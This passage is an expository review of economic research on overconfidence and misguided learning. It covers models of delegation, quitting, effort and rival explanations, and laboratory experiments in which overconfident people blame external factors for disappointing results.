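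Of the 13 percentage points of work that this person wrongly keeps, about 5 come directly from overconfidence and 8 from the false belief about the teammate. The two errors add up because overrating oneself and underrating a teammate both lead a person to delegate less. If the person had been required to split the work equally, their estimate of the teammate would have settled at 0.80.

Heidhues and colleagues compare this process to the "set-up-to-fail syndrome" that Manzoni and Barsoux described in management. A subordinate does worse than expected, and the manager responds with closer control and duller tasks. The subordinate then loses motivation and performs worse, which seems to justify the manager's response. In the delegation model, by contrast, the teammate's ability is fixed.

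Another of their applications allows for this change in behaviour. In it, an employer can enforce visible effort, such as writing reports, but employees then choose to put less effort into other things, such as helping colleagues. Intrinsically motivated employees need less enforcement. An employer who overrates the organisation is disappointed by its results, concludes that the employees lack motivation, and demands more reports. The employees then help one another less, and the results get worse.

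*A multi-agent model of misspecified learning with overconfidence* (Ba and Gindin, 2023) studies two overconfident teammates who choose their effort while learning about their project or each other. Each explains disappointing results by underrating the project or the partner. In some settings, one agent's response to its false belief distorts what the other learns, and both become steadily more mistaken. In others, each agent's response limits the other's error.

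After only a few results, an overconfident manager may think more highly of an employee than a modest one would. In *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019) compare a confident manager, who believes he is highly skilled, with a modest one, who believes he is not. Both think the employee is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. If a project almost always succeeds when both people are skilled and almost always fails otherwise, the confident manager concludes from a failure that the employee is unskilled, while the modest manager learns almost nothing about the employee. If one skilled person is enough, the confident manager attributes a failure to bad luck, because he thinks his own skill should have been sufficient, while the modest manager concludes that the employee is unskilled.

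This exception does not last. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq show that if the two managers keep working in the same conditions, the confident one eventually rates those conditions lower than the other does, regardless of how his skill and the employee's combine.

### When to quit

Heidhues and colleagues show that an overconfident agent may give up a task that it should have continued, whereas the usual view is that overconfident people persist for too long. They agree with the usual view that overconfident people start things they should avoid.

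In the effort example, suppose the agent can leave for an outside option worth 1.45 per period. An agent with an accurate view of its ability expects 1.5 from the task and stays. The overconfident agent expects 2.5 at first, so it has an even stronger reason to start. Its expectation falls to 1.556 after the first stage and 1.445 after the second, when it leaves. It could have produced 1.5 by staying, and it quits while still believing it has twice its actual ability.

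Their fourth proposition states the general result for outside options worth more than the overconfident agent's long-run output but less than the best an accurate agent could achieve. As the agents' initial uncertainty about the external factor shrinks towards zero, the probability that the overconfident agent eventually leaves for good approaches 1, and the probability that an accurate agent ever leaves approaches 0. The condition on uncertainty is necessary because an accurate agent with a vague initial belief might also leave after a run of bad luck.

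With little initial uncertainty, the value of the outside option determines which mistake the overconfident agent makes:

| Value of outside option | Accurate agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2.5 | Does not start | Does not start |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | Does not start | Starts, then leaves |
| 1.427 to 1.5 | Starts and stays | Starts, then leaves |
| Below 1.427 | Starts and stays | Starts and stays |

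The usual view fits the second row, and most of the evidence concerns that row. Heidhues and colleagues cite studies in which founders of small companies had overconfident expectations of growth, and others in which overconfident chief executives were more likely to make acquisitions and pursue innovations. In the experiment reported in *Choosing Complexity* (2026), overconfidence predicted choosing the more complex task in both pairs offered, after controlling for cognitive ability. The experiment did not examine how long people stayed with a task. Heidhues and colleagues found no direct evidence for the third row, and note only that many documented effects of overconfidence in business involve pursuing new directions rather than persisting in old ones.

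The agent correctly concludes that the outside option is worth more than the 1.43 it was producing. Its mistake was to cut its effort. If it had been required to keep its effort at 1, it would have correctly predicted its output of 1.5 and stayed. Once it leaves, it receives no further evidence about the task, so it has no opportunity to discover the mistake.

Overconfidence can also produce pessimism quickly. In another example from Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, a project with an unskilled employee succeeds a third of the time whoever manages it. With a skilled employee, it succeeds two-thirds of the time under an unskilled manager and almost always under a skilled one. An unskilled manager who thinks he is skilled initially puts the chance of success at 67%, while one who knows he is unskilled puts it at 50%. After a single failure, the overconfident manager is almost certain that the employee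 is unskilled and lowers his estimate to 33%, while the realistic manager lowers his estimate only to 44%.

An overconfident agent may also overrate the alternatives. If another task depends on ability too, the agent expects to do very well at it, since it has had no disappointing results there to explain. Heidhues and colleagues predict that the agent will move from one such task to the next, then settle on a task in which ability matters less. In the effort example, the agent begins each new task with a correct belief about φ and the right effort, so it would lose only what it uses up in moving and whatever it gives up by settling on the last task.

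Changing environments may also correct the overconfidence. *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021), a later version of Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's paper, studies agents that are unsure of their own ability and can exchange their environment for a randomly chosen one. Suppose that success rates are 20% for an unskilled agent in a bad environment, 80% for a skilled agent in a good one, and 50% for the other two combinations. An agent that succeeds half the time cannot tell whether it is skilled in a bad environment or unskilled in a good one. If it considers only its immediate prospects, it will leave whenever it entered the environment believing it was probably skilled.

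An unskilled but overconfident agent therefore leaves even good environments. But it also encounters bad ones, where it succeeds only 20% of the time. A skilled agent would rarely do so badly for long, so the agent loses confidence until it is content to stay in a good environment, where it earns as much as an unskilled agent can. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that this is certain to happen eventually, for patient agents too. An underconfident skilled agent may do worse, because it can settle in a bad environment and attribute its 50% success rate to its surroundings.

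The two models predict different long-run harm from overconfidence because the agent in Heidhues and colleagues' model never doubts its ability. If the unskilled agent in the other model were just as certain that it was skilled, it would never stop moving.

### When overconfidence does no lasting harm

Overconfidence does no lasting harm if ability and the external factor affect output only through a single combined quantity. Suppose that output depends on the total ability of a team:

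*Q* = (*a* + φ)*e* − *e*²/2,

again with *A* = Φ = 1 and *ã* = 2. The best effort equals the total, *a* + φ, which is 2, and it produces an output of 2. The overconfident agent starts by assuming that the total is 3, so it works at 3 and expects to produce 4.5. It produces 1.5, and the only explanation it can find is that φ is 0. This is unfair to the teammate, but it makes the total 2, which is correct. The agent lowers its effort to 2 and produces as much as an agent with no false beliefs.

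In their fifth proposition, Heidhues and colleagues show that this condition is nearly necessary. An agent with a wrong belief about its ability ends up with the best action, whatever the true values and the size of its error, if and only if its long-run actions are the same as they would be with an output function of this combined form. In such a task, no amount of data on output can separate ability from the external factor φ. Statisticians normally treat this as an obstacle to learning, but here it protects the agent, because the agent needs only the combined quantity and its error about φ exactly cancels its error about itself.

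In the earlier effort example, the errors do not cancel. Ability adds to output but does not change the return to extra effort, which depends only on φ. When the agent lowers its estimate of φ to explain its disappointing output, it also lowers its previously correct estimate of the return to effort.

Many tasks lie between these cases. If the best effort rises with ability, an overconfident agent that starts with a correct view of its surroundings works too hard at first. As it becomes pessimistic about them, it works less, which brings its effort closer to the best level. It may stop near that level or fall below it, after which each further cut lowers output and makes the agent more pessimistic. According to Heidhues and colleagues, self-defeating learning occurs when the best action depends sufficiently less on ability than on the external factor, or when the two shift the best action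 in opposite directions, as in delegation.

### Whether confidence motivates

The prediction that overconfident people eventually work less conflicts with a long tradition in psychology and economics. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, argued that confidence helps people start and persevere with difficult projects. They assumed that ability and effort are complements, meaning that effort achieves more for an able person, and that people have imperfect willpower because they give extra weight to present costs and benefits.

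Suppose a project takes effort valued at 30 on the day it is done and brings a benefit valued at 100 later if it succeeds. The chance of success is the person's ability. A person planning in advance would want to do the project if that chance is above 30%. When the day comes, a person who gives later benefits half the weight of present effort will do it only if the chance seems to be above 60%. If they know that their chance is 50%, they will put the project off and lose an expected gain of 20. If they believe that it is 70%, they will do the work and get that expected gain. Someone who underweights later benefits in this way may therefore reasonably avoid learning their true ability.

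The same belief harms someone whose real chance is 20%, because they will do the work and lose 10 on average. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge this risk and cite a review by Leary and Downs, who found that people with high self-esteem persevere more after failure but sometimes persist with problems that have no solution. In this model, confidence has no motivational value for people with perfect willpower, and accurate information about their ability can only help them.

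Whether confidence raises effort in the long run depends on how strongly ability increases the return to effort. Heidhues and colleagues accept that overconfidence can increase effort when the two are strong complements. They predict the opposite when ability and effort have separate effects, or when they are only weak complements. Adding a term *s a e* to the effort example makes it possible to compare these cases:

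*Q* = (*a* + *e*)φ + *s a e* − *e*²/2.

The number *s* measures how much a unit of ability adds to the return to effort. With *A* = Φ = 1 and *ã* = 2, as before, an agent that starts with a correct belief about φ behaves as follows:

| *s* | Best effort | Effort at first | Long-run effort | Long-run belief about φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.59 |
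| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 0.24 |

At *s* = 0.25, ability and effort are complements, and the agent works too hard at first but too little in the long run. At *s* = 1, it still works too hard in the long run, but by much less than at first. The two errors cancel at a value of *s* that depends on the agent's confidence, here 1/*ã* = 0.5. An experiment that measured effort only at the start would show that confidence increases effort in every row except the first.

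Experience could also remove the motivating effect that Bénabou and Tirole describe. In their model, the return to effort depends on ability multiplied by the value of success, and the person decides about the project only once. If the person instead repeated similar tasks, was certain of an inflated ability, and had to learn the value of success from their total payoffs, then ability and the value of success (the external factor) would matter only through their product, as Heidhues and colleagues' fifth proposition requires. The person would come to underrate the value of success by just enough to choose the same effort as someone who judged their ability accurately, so overconfidence would no longer help them overcome weak willpower.

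Extra effort might also be valuable in teams. When teammates share what they produce, each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit, so they tend to work too little. *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork* (Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto, 2024) tested whether overconfidence helps. In the experiment, 240 people, mostly students, worked in pairs on a computer task, clicking to move a tray and catch falling balls. Each click had a cost, and the pair shared the revenue equally. A catch earned more for participants who had ranked higher in a general knowledge quiz, so ability and effort were complements.

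Half the participants took an easy quiz and overestimated their rank among twelve people by 1.2 places on average. The other half took a hard quiz and underestimated theirs by about 0.5. The easy-quiz group then put in 21.1% more effort. Team revenue rose with overconfidence, and participants earned more when their teammate was more overconfident. Their own overconfidence raised their earnings only up to a point. Participants knew how much their teammates overrated themselves but did not work harder in response.

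This is good evidence that confidence raises effort when the rules of the task make ability and effort complements. The 21.1% is the difference between an overconfident group and an underconfident one, so the effect of overconfidence relative to accurate beliefs is probably smaller. Although participants repeated the task eight times, the experiment left little room for misguided learning, because they knew their teammate's ability and could not work out their own from the payoff information.

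Theoretical work on teams also finds that overconfidence can help. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) describes a team whose members' contributions complement one another. In equilibrium, every member overestimates what they can contribute, which makes the team more efficient. In Ba and Gindin's model, overconfidence can also leave agents better off, even though it distorts what they learn.

### Task difficulty and expected progress

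Ability and effort can also be substitutes. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of rewards that depend on passing a threshold, such as graduating or getting tenure. A student who is confident of passing has little reason to work harder and may coast. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why some people play down their past successes before an exam.

Whether good news about ability increases effort may depend on how difficult the task is. Izgarshev and Lukyanov (2025), in *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty*, model tasks in which effort helps most when a person is close to the required standard. On an easy task, the less able person is closer to the standard, while the more able one is well above it. On a difficult task, the more able person is closer, and the less able one is too far below for effort to make much difference.

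Suppose that effort raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points for a person close to the standard and by 10 points for anyone else, and that it is worthwhile only if the gain is at least 25 points. Praise will then reduce effort on an easy task and increase it on a difficult one. A less able person who believes they are highly able will neglect easy tasks where effort would be worthwhile and work hard at difficult ones where it is not.

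Feedback can also contain information about the task. In Izgarshev and Lukyanov's model, an evaluator knows how difficult the task is and can pay for a test that reveals a person's ability. If 70% of people are highly able, difficult tasks are rare and the test costs the equivalent of 25 points, the evaluator pays for it only when the task is difficult. A person asked to take the test can therefore infer that the task is difficult, and will interpret the result accordingly. If everyone knew the difficulty, the evaluator would never pay for the test. On a difficult task, untested people would all work, because the average gain is 31 points, whereas a test would discourage the less able.

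Expectations about one's own progress matter too. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, derived how fast a person, animal or neural network should learn when faster learning costs more effort. If the cost is β times the square of the learning rate, and future performance matters as much as present performance, the best learning rate at time *t* is

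μ(*t*) = √((*P*(*T*) − *P*(*t*))/β),

where *P*(*t*) is current performance and *P*(*T*) is the performance the learner will reach by the end. The learner should therefore spend an amount of effort, βμ², equal to the improvement still to come. It should work hardest at the beginning, and stop when it has nothing left to gain.

Njaradi and colleagues relate the expected improvement to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. A learner that is now at 50% and will reach 75%, but expects to reach 100%, will spend twice as much effort as it should. In their simulations, learners whose estimates of final performance were wrong by up to 20% still did better than the best strategy with a constant learning rate. Learners with larger errors could do worse than that strategy.

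In this model, as in Bénabou and Tirole's, overconfidence leads to more effort, and it can also produce the excessive persistence usually attributed to it. A learner that has reached its limit but still expects to improve will keep putting in effort without making progress unless it revises its forecast. Njaradi and colleagues' simulated learners revised their forecasts by comparing their current progress with memories of earlier tasks, and the forecasts became more accurate as those memories accumulated.

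## Why experience may fail to correct overconfidence

The theory of misguided learning assumes that an agent is certain its ability is higher than it really is. A rational learner would be less certain and would treat a disappointing result as evidence about its ability as well as its surroundings. After enough results, one might expect it to discover that it is less able than it thought, which would make misguided learning temporary.

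Heidhues and colleagues reply that this argument predicts too little overconfidence, because it implies that experienced people would know their own ability. They cite truck drivers who persistently overestimate how productive they will be, and chief executives who overrate their firms' prospects despite plentiful feedback. Economists have proposed several explanations for why such overconfidence persists, which differ in what they assume about the learner.

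### Why the data may not expose the error

An overconfident agent whose beliefs have settled can check them against its results and find nothing wrong. In Heidhues and colleagues' sixth proposition, the agent goes through an unlimited record of past periods, subtracts the output it would have predicted in each from the output it got, and treats the difference as random noise. In the long run, the noise it calculates has exactly the distribution it expects, whether it uses every period or any selection fixed in advance.

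The matching example with *k* = 0.5 shows how this can happen. The overconfident agent settled at action −2, believing that its ability was 1 and the external factor was −2, when both were actually 0. The table gives the average output that each explanation predicts.

| Action | Agent's explanation | True explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |

The two explanations predict the same output at action −2, so repeating that action cannot help the agent tell which one is true. Results from other actions could, but the agent sees no reason to try them.

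Suppose that someone makes the agent alternate between −2 and 0. It expects to lose 1 by moving from −2 to 0 but gains 1 instead. As long as it believes its ability is 1, it needs an external factor of −2 to explain its results at one action and −0.67 at the other, so no single value explains both. Heidhues and colleagues show that this holds generally when the best action does not rise with ability. The agent underestimates how much a higher action would add to its output, so its predictions must be wrong for at least one of any two actions it keeps taking. This is true even if the trials become rarer over time, as long as they never stop.

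The agent did take higher actions on its way down to −2, but those results make up a share of the record that shrinks toward zero as the record grows. A more demanding check, such as whether the agent's beliefs settled at the right speed, might still catch the error. Heidhues and colleagues cannot say whether the agent would pass that check, and they doubt that ordinary people run such tests. Their proposition is also narrower than the objection. It shows that an agent with no doubts will find no reason to start doubting, but it leaves open what happens to an agent that had doubts from the beginning.

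### Learning to be overconfident

Heidhues and colleagues' seventh proposition concerns an agent that starts out unsure of both its ability and its surroundings. Besides its output, this agent sees a noisy measure of its own contribution relative to everything else:

*r* = *a* − (φ − *L*(*e* − φ)) + *B* + noise.

*B* is a bias in the agent's own favour. The agent believes that *B* is zero.

Output is *a* + φ − *L*(*e* − φ) + noise, so averaging the two measures leaves only ability, half the bias and some noise. The agent's estimate of its ability therefore converges to *A* + *B*/2. If *B* is 2 and true ability is 0, the agent becomes certain that its ability is 1. It then draws the same false conclusion about its surroundings as an agent that was certain from the start, and with *k* = 0.5 it again ends up at −2.

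There is good evidence for a bias of this kind. Heidhues and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly in which husbands and wives each estimated their own share of various household chores, and the two estimates typically added up to more than 100%. Heidhues and colleagues assume that the bias affects the agent's view of its own contribution but not of total output, because contributions are more a matter of opinion.

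*Learning to Be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) describes a related process in which traders infer their own ability from their successes and failures but take too much credit for the successes. Their overconfidence rises early in their careers and then declines with experience. In Heidhues and colleagues' version, overconfidence never declines, because the bias distorts every observation by the same amount and the agent never suspects it.

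With this reply, the agent can change its mind about its ability, but it now has a different fixed error, the belief that its own impressions are fair. Heidhues and colleagues accept this, and argue that any model in which people reason correctly until they know their own ability would contradict the evidence that overconfidence lasts. Alternating between actions would still expose the problem, since the agent's output at action 0 would average 0 when it expected −2.

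### Learning about oneself by changing surroundings

Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model does not assume such a fixed error. Their agent starts by overestimating its ability, but it assigns some probability to the truth and reasons correctly about both its ability and its environment. What it learns depends on the environments it encounters.

In the previous section's example, the success rate is 20% for an unskilled agent in a bad environment, 80% for a skilled agent in a good one, and 50% otherwise. An unskilled agent might start out 90% sure that it is skilled and consider good and bad environments equally likely. If it succeeds at five of its first ten tasks, it will still be exactly 90% sure that it is skilled, but will now think there is an 82% chance that its environment is bad. If it succeeds at only two, its confidence in its skill will fall to 53%.

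An agent therefore does not get better at judging its own ability in an environment where it succeeds half the time, however long it stays. To judge its ability more accurately, it needs an environment where the results fit only one level of ability.

Moving frequently would also help. An agent that changed environment after every task would succeed 65% of the time if skilled and 35% if unskilled, so it could tell which it was from its overall record. The effects of the environment would average out instead of staying confounded with ability. The agent would need to keep its record when it moved and know roughly how common good environments are.

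Heidhues and colleagues are less hopeful about moving between tasks. They suggest that it may slow an agent's learning about itself, because the agent keeps meeting new circumstances to learn about. Both effects are plausible. An agent can blame its first few failures in a new environment on that environment, but if it has some doubt about itself, it cannot keep blaming a long series of randomly chosen environments for its poor results.

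In this model, underconfidence can outlast overconfidence, because an underconfident agent may settle before it has collected the evidence that would correct it.

### Switching between rival explanations

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different kind of learner. This learner uses one explanation at a time to interpret its results and choose its actions, while keeping a rival explanation in reserve.

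In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 1.5 or 5. Average sales equal (effort + talent) × demand. True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. The artist knows this formula but is wrong about his talent. He estimates demand from his sales, and chooses effort 0 if he thinks demand is below 1.5, effort 2 if he thinks it is above 3.5, and effort 1 in between.

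| Believed talent | Effort | Average sales | Demand inferred | Next effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (overconfident) | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 (overconfident) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The overconfident artist settles at effort 0, where his explanation predicts his sales exactly. The correct explanation predicts the same sales at that effort, so further sales do not favor it. The underconfident artist never settles. He infers from high sales that demand is strong and works harder, but the results then look too weak for such strong demand. He moves back and forth between two levels of effort, which is the test that would expose an overconfident agent. His explanation cannot fit the sales at both levels with a single level of demand, so evidence for a correct rival explanation grows without limit.

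The learner compares explanations by the probability each assigned to all the results so far, averaged over the demand levels it allowed at the outset. It switches when an alternative's probability exceeds the current explanation's by some factor, such as 10, and switches back if the original explanation later leads by the same factor. A larger factor makes the learner less willing to switch. Ba calls an explanation globally robust if, from suitable starting beliefs, it has some chance of lasting forever against any alternative, including the truth. A learner may therefore still abandon an overconfident explanation that is globally robust.

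Starting beliefs matter because the comparison covers the whole record. With a factor of 10, the overconfident artist must initially have given at least 10% probability to a demand of 1 to be sure of keeping his view. Suppose he gave it only 5% and his effort was 0 throughout. A rival model that started with the true talent and demand would eventually fit about 20 times better, so he would switch. A vaguer rival, with the right talent but only 20% on the right demand, would fit about 4 times better, so he would not switch. False but definite beliefs can therefore withstand a true but vague alternative. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba infers that anyone who wants to change a person's mind should propose the alternative early, before that person's beliefs become entrenched.

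The general result assumes the conditions under which Heidhues and colleagues found self-defeating learning, and also that some value of the external factor could explain the average output at each action. Under these assumptions, every degree of overconfidence is globally robust, and so is mild underconfidence. As underconfidence grows, ranges that are robust alternate with ranges that are not. Ba suggests this may help explain why overconfidence is more common than underconfidence.

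The difference depends on effort coming in steps. If the artist could choose any effort, with the same cost formula, the underconfident artist would also settle, choosing an effort of about 1.44 and believing that demand is about 3.39. That belief would predict his sales exactly. Ba's *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025) proves that some range of underconfident beliefs fails for any set of separate effort levels. But with very small steps, the artist would cycle between two nearly identical efforts, and evidence against his underconfidence would build up very slowly.

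Using one explanation at a time also helps the error persist. An artist might instead give some probability to the truth and the rest to a talent of 2 with a demand of 1, and maximise his expected profit for the current period. If he gives the truth less than 50%, he chooses effort 0, where both explanations predict the same sales, so he never learns which is right. His reasoning contains no error, so this case directly answers the original objection. But it also requires effort to come in separate steps. If he could adjust his effort freely, even slight doubt would move him away from the level at which the explanations agree, and his sales would begin to favour the truth. A patient artist might also try effort 1, which would cost him 0.5 if his usual explanation were right. Ba assumes that the learner does not experiment to compare explanations.

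Direct evidence about ability can remove the advantage of overconfidence. In another of Ba's examples, a worker of ability 1 has a teammate of ability 3 and receives regular, unbiased performance reviews. No belief about the teammate can account for the reviews, so overconfidence is no longer globally robust. It can still persist if the worker considers only small changes to his beliefs and rules out that his teammate is more able than he is. He believes that both have ability 2, so he expects an average output of 8 and an average review of 4, when the true averages are 9 and 1. A slightly lower estimate of his own ability would fit the reviews better. But he would then have to lower his estimate of his teammate's ability too, and this would worsen the fit to output by more than it improved the fit to the reviews.

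Considering more alternatives does not always help. A learner with many rival explanations will probably find one that happens to fit its first few results, and may abandon even a true explanation. Ba shows that robust explanations stay robust if the factor required for switching exceeds the number of rivals. But if outcomes are continuous and the learner judges each explanation by its best-fitting version, a sufficiently flexible rival can displace any explanation, whether true or overconfident, whatever the factor.

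In other models, confidence determines how much evidence the agent collects, which can make underconfidence last longer than overconfidence. Ba gives the example of an investor choosing between risky assets and a safe one. An investor who is extremely pessimistic about the market buys only the safe asset, so he learns nothing about the others and stays pessimistic. An extremely optimistic investor buys risky assets and discovers his mistake from their returns. The same applies to a worker who doubts his ability too much to attempt a project. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, studies rational learners who work harder when they are more confident. If they believe that effort reliably improves results, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average. If they believe that effort increases their exposure to chance, they end up overconfident.

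Neither overconfidence nor underconfidence is more durable in general. Overconfidence lasts when it leads the agent to settle on an action whose results fit its inflated view of its ability at least as well as they fit the truth. Underconfidence lasts when it keeps the agent away from tasks that would give it information about its ability.

### Unnoticed evidence and inherited errors

Ba's learner uses every result it receives. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2020), Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein study people who would recognise their mistake if they noticed the right data, but who pay attention only to data that seem relevant under their current beliefs. Such a person can overlook decisive evidence indefinitely. A worker who is certain of his ability would consider a performance review irrelevant, so the reviews in Ba's example might not help him. Similarly, an agent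 that had to alternate between two actions might record only its average result across both and miss the difference between them.

This explanation doesn't assume that people are reluctant to change their minds. It predicts that they will stay overconfident even when feedback is freely available, and that drawing their attention to the feedback may correct this. They could learn a lot from data they already have, whereas the settled agent in Heidhues and colleagues' model has to act differently to get useful data.

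False beliefs can also outlast the individuals who hold them. In *Which misspecifications persist*, Fudenberg and Lanzani model a population in which each generation learns from the results of the one before, and explanations that lead to better actions become more common. An explanation can persist despite a rival that fits the data better if the rival leads people to actions with lower payoffs. Ba's learner compares explanations only by how well they fit, so it can make the opposite mistake and keep a better-fitting explanation when a worse-fitting one would lead to better actions.

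In both models, a belief that exactly predicts the results of acting on it is hard to dislodge. Fudenberg and Lanzani consider a few people who begin to allow for additional possibilities. The old belief still explains everything these people see, so they may keep it and act as before. Likewise, an overconfident manager who becomes willing to consider that their ability is lower than they thought may find that blaming the team explains the results just as well.

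### The wish to think well of oneself

Most of these explanations would apply even to an agent that doesn't care about its image. The biased view of one's contribution may be an exception, since it could come from vanity, but it could also come from remembering one's own work better than other people's.

Other theories assume that confidence is pleasant. In *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (2006), Kőszegi studied people who use Bayes' rule but enjoy believing that they are able, which affects when they stop looking for information. Suppose half of a population is able, and anyone can repeat a test that is right 75% of the time. Everyone starts out 50% sure that they are able and keeps testing until they are 75% sure. In the long run, two-thirds of the population stop at 75%, and the other third become almost certain that they are not able. A quarter of those who stopped are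 wrong and will never find out, because they no longer take the test. The average belief is still 50%, so the population does not overestimate itself on average, even though most people think they are probably able.

The wish to feel confident can also distort how people interpret the information they do receive. In *Managing self-confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the pleasure of confidence against the worse decisions it leads to, and so give good news about themselves more weight than bad news.

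Giving good news more weight than bad news does not guarantee lasting overconfidence. If feedback is right 75% of the time, a person of low ability receives, on average, three pieces of bad news for each piece of good news. Their confidence will keep growing only if they give good news more than three times the weight of bad news. If feedback is right only 55% of the time, about 1.22 times the weight is enough. A modest bias can therefore sustain overconfidence when feedback is very noisy, but not when it is clear.

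People may hold the fixed belief assumed in the theory of misguided learning because they wish to think well of themselves. Heidhues and colleagues observe that blaming the surroundings is then attractive because, if the person's action is fixed, they can keep their flattering belief and still predict their results correctly. The belief does them no harm in that case, but it does once self-defeating learning begins.

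The two kinds of theory make different predictions about beliefs that have nothing to do with self-image. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, ability can stand for anything the agent is stubbornly optimistic about, such as a policy tool that a policymaker believes in. Their mechanism, like Ba's, should work the same way for such beliefs. If the wish to think well of oneself is responsible instead, people should learn more accurately about a stranger's ability than about their own.

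## Experiments on overconfident people learning from ambiguous results

To test the theory of misguided learning, researchers need to know the true external factor and measure what people believe about it and about themselves. This is rarely possible in a workplace or school, so the direct tests come from laboratories and online platforms. They test whether overconfident people underrate the external factor, and whether acting on that false belief makes it even less accurate.

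### A marker that halves every score

Marray and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to answer five sets of eight verbal reasoning questions. A computer halved the number of correct answers and paid $0.05 for each resulting mark. Participants knew that the computer rejected a fixed share of correct answers, but not how large a share, and they saw only their total mark. The external factor was the computer's marking accuracy, which was 0.5.

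After seeing each mark, participants bid for an accurately marked bonus test that would pay $0.20 per correct answer. The computer later picked one of the bids and a random price. Anyone whose bid was at least as high as the price paid the price, not the bid, and took the test. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what one expects to earn, so a bid of $1.00 implies that the person expects five correct answers. If that person's latest mark was 2, Marray and colleagues inferred that the person believed the marker's accuracy was 2/5, or 0.4.

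Of the 226 people recruited, 189 passed the attention checks. They answered an average of 3.9 questions correctly per set, but their bids implied that they expected 5.2.

Overconfident participants spent 47 seconds less on each successive set, and the others spent 33 seconds less. People speed up with practice anyway, so Marray and colleagues treat only the difference, 14.05 seconds per round, as evidence of misguided learning. With a standard error of 9.34, the difference is 1.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 10% level only in a one-sided test. The overconfident participants also kept scoring about the same as they sped up, so the experiment did not show the fall in output that drives self-defeating learning.

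The evidence on beliefs is also weak. Overconfident participants' estimates of the marker's accuracy were significantly lower after the second, third and fourth rounds than after the first, by 0.037 to 0.039. After the fifth round, the difference was only 0.008 and was not significant. Marray and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for each person's previous belief. It gives a fall of about 0.01 per round, or 0.05 over the experiment. But the model is not very reliable, because the estimated influence of the previous belief changes from positive to negative depending on which earlier data they use.

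The method for inferring beliefs adds more doubt. The computer always halved the score, so the inferred belief is half the person's actual score divided by the score their bid implies. Someone who makes the same bid every round will seem to trust the marker less whenever they answer fewer questions correctly.

### Classifying people with a single question

Marray and colleagues measured overconfidence once, after the first set of questions and before showing participants their mark. They asked participants how many questions they had answered correctly and paid $0.10 for a correct guess. They classed the 149 people who guessed too high as overconfident and the other 40 as underconfident, although some of those 40 had guessed correctly.

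The question shows that participants overestimated their scores as a group, by an average of 2.45 questions out of eight, which is too much to be bad luck. The question is much less reliable for classifying individuals. Someone who knows they can solve half of such questions might have no idea how they did on one particular set. They would guess four, but 36% of the time they would score three or fewer and count as overconfident despite judging their ability correctly.

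The overconfident group therefore probably contains many people who had an unlucky first round, and the other group many who had a lucky one. Consistent with this, the other group's scores later fell by 0.17 questions per round. Luck also distorts the comparison of average inferred beliefs after the first round, which were 0.31 in the overconfident group and 0.76 in the other. A low first score makes a person more likely to count as overconfident and also lowers their inferred belief, so some of this difference would appear even if nobody had learned anything.

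In the theory, underconfident people's beliefs should draw closer together as they learn. Marray and colleagues found no significant narrowing of the spread in beliefs between the first round and the last, though they did find some when they excluded people who had guessed their scores correctly. These comparisons included at most 40 people, so they are weak evidence either way.

The researchers suggest that the effects were small because participants partly revised their opinions of themselves. They could not check this because they didn't ask participants to assess themselves again. The test questions came from a practice book for a British school entrance exam, and adults may not have minded admitting that they were bad at them.

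### Guessing a hidden number

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, used a design that separates the two predicted effects. In 2017, 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn, took an IQ test. A week later, without learning their results, they chose between lotteries with known odds and a bet on outscoring a randomly chosen participant. Their choices showed where they thought they ranked. On average, the 79 men who overrated their rank did so by about 30 percentile points, and the 79 who underrated it did so by about 20. The other 13 judged it correctly. Overrating one's rank is overplacement, but it had the same role here as overconfidence has in the theory, because the payoff formula used rank in place of ability.

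The men then tried to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. They had four guesses, and after each one they saw a payoff close to

20 + 0.8 × (28.6*A* + Φ − 0.48|*e* − Φ|),

where *A* is the man's rank as a fraction, Φ is the hidden number and *e* is his guess. This is the matching version of Heidhues and colleagues' model, with *k* = 0.48. Printed tables listed the payoff for every combination of guess, number and rank, so nobody had to do the algebra, and the men were free to consider any rank they liked.

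For example, take a man at 52.5% who is certain that he is at 62.5%, when the hidden number is 0. Götte and Kozakiewicz told everyone to guess 0 first. If he then followed the theory exactly, this would happen:

| Guess | Payoff expected | Payoff received | Number that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3 | 32.0 | −1.9 |
| −2 | 32.7 | 31.2 | −3.2 |
| −3 | 31.9 | 30.9 | −3.9 |
| −4 | 31.1 | 30.5 | −4.5 |

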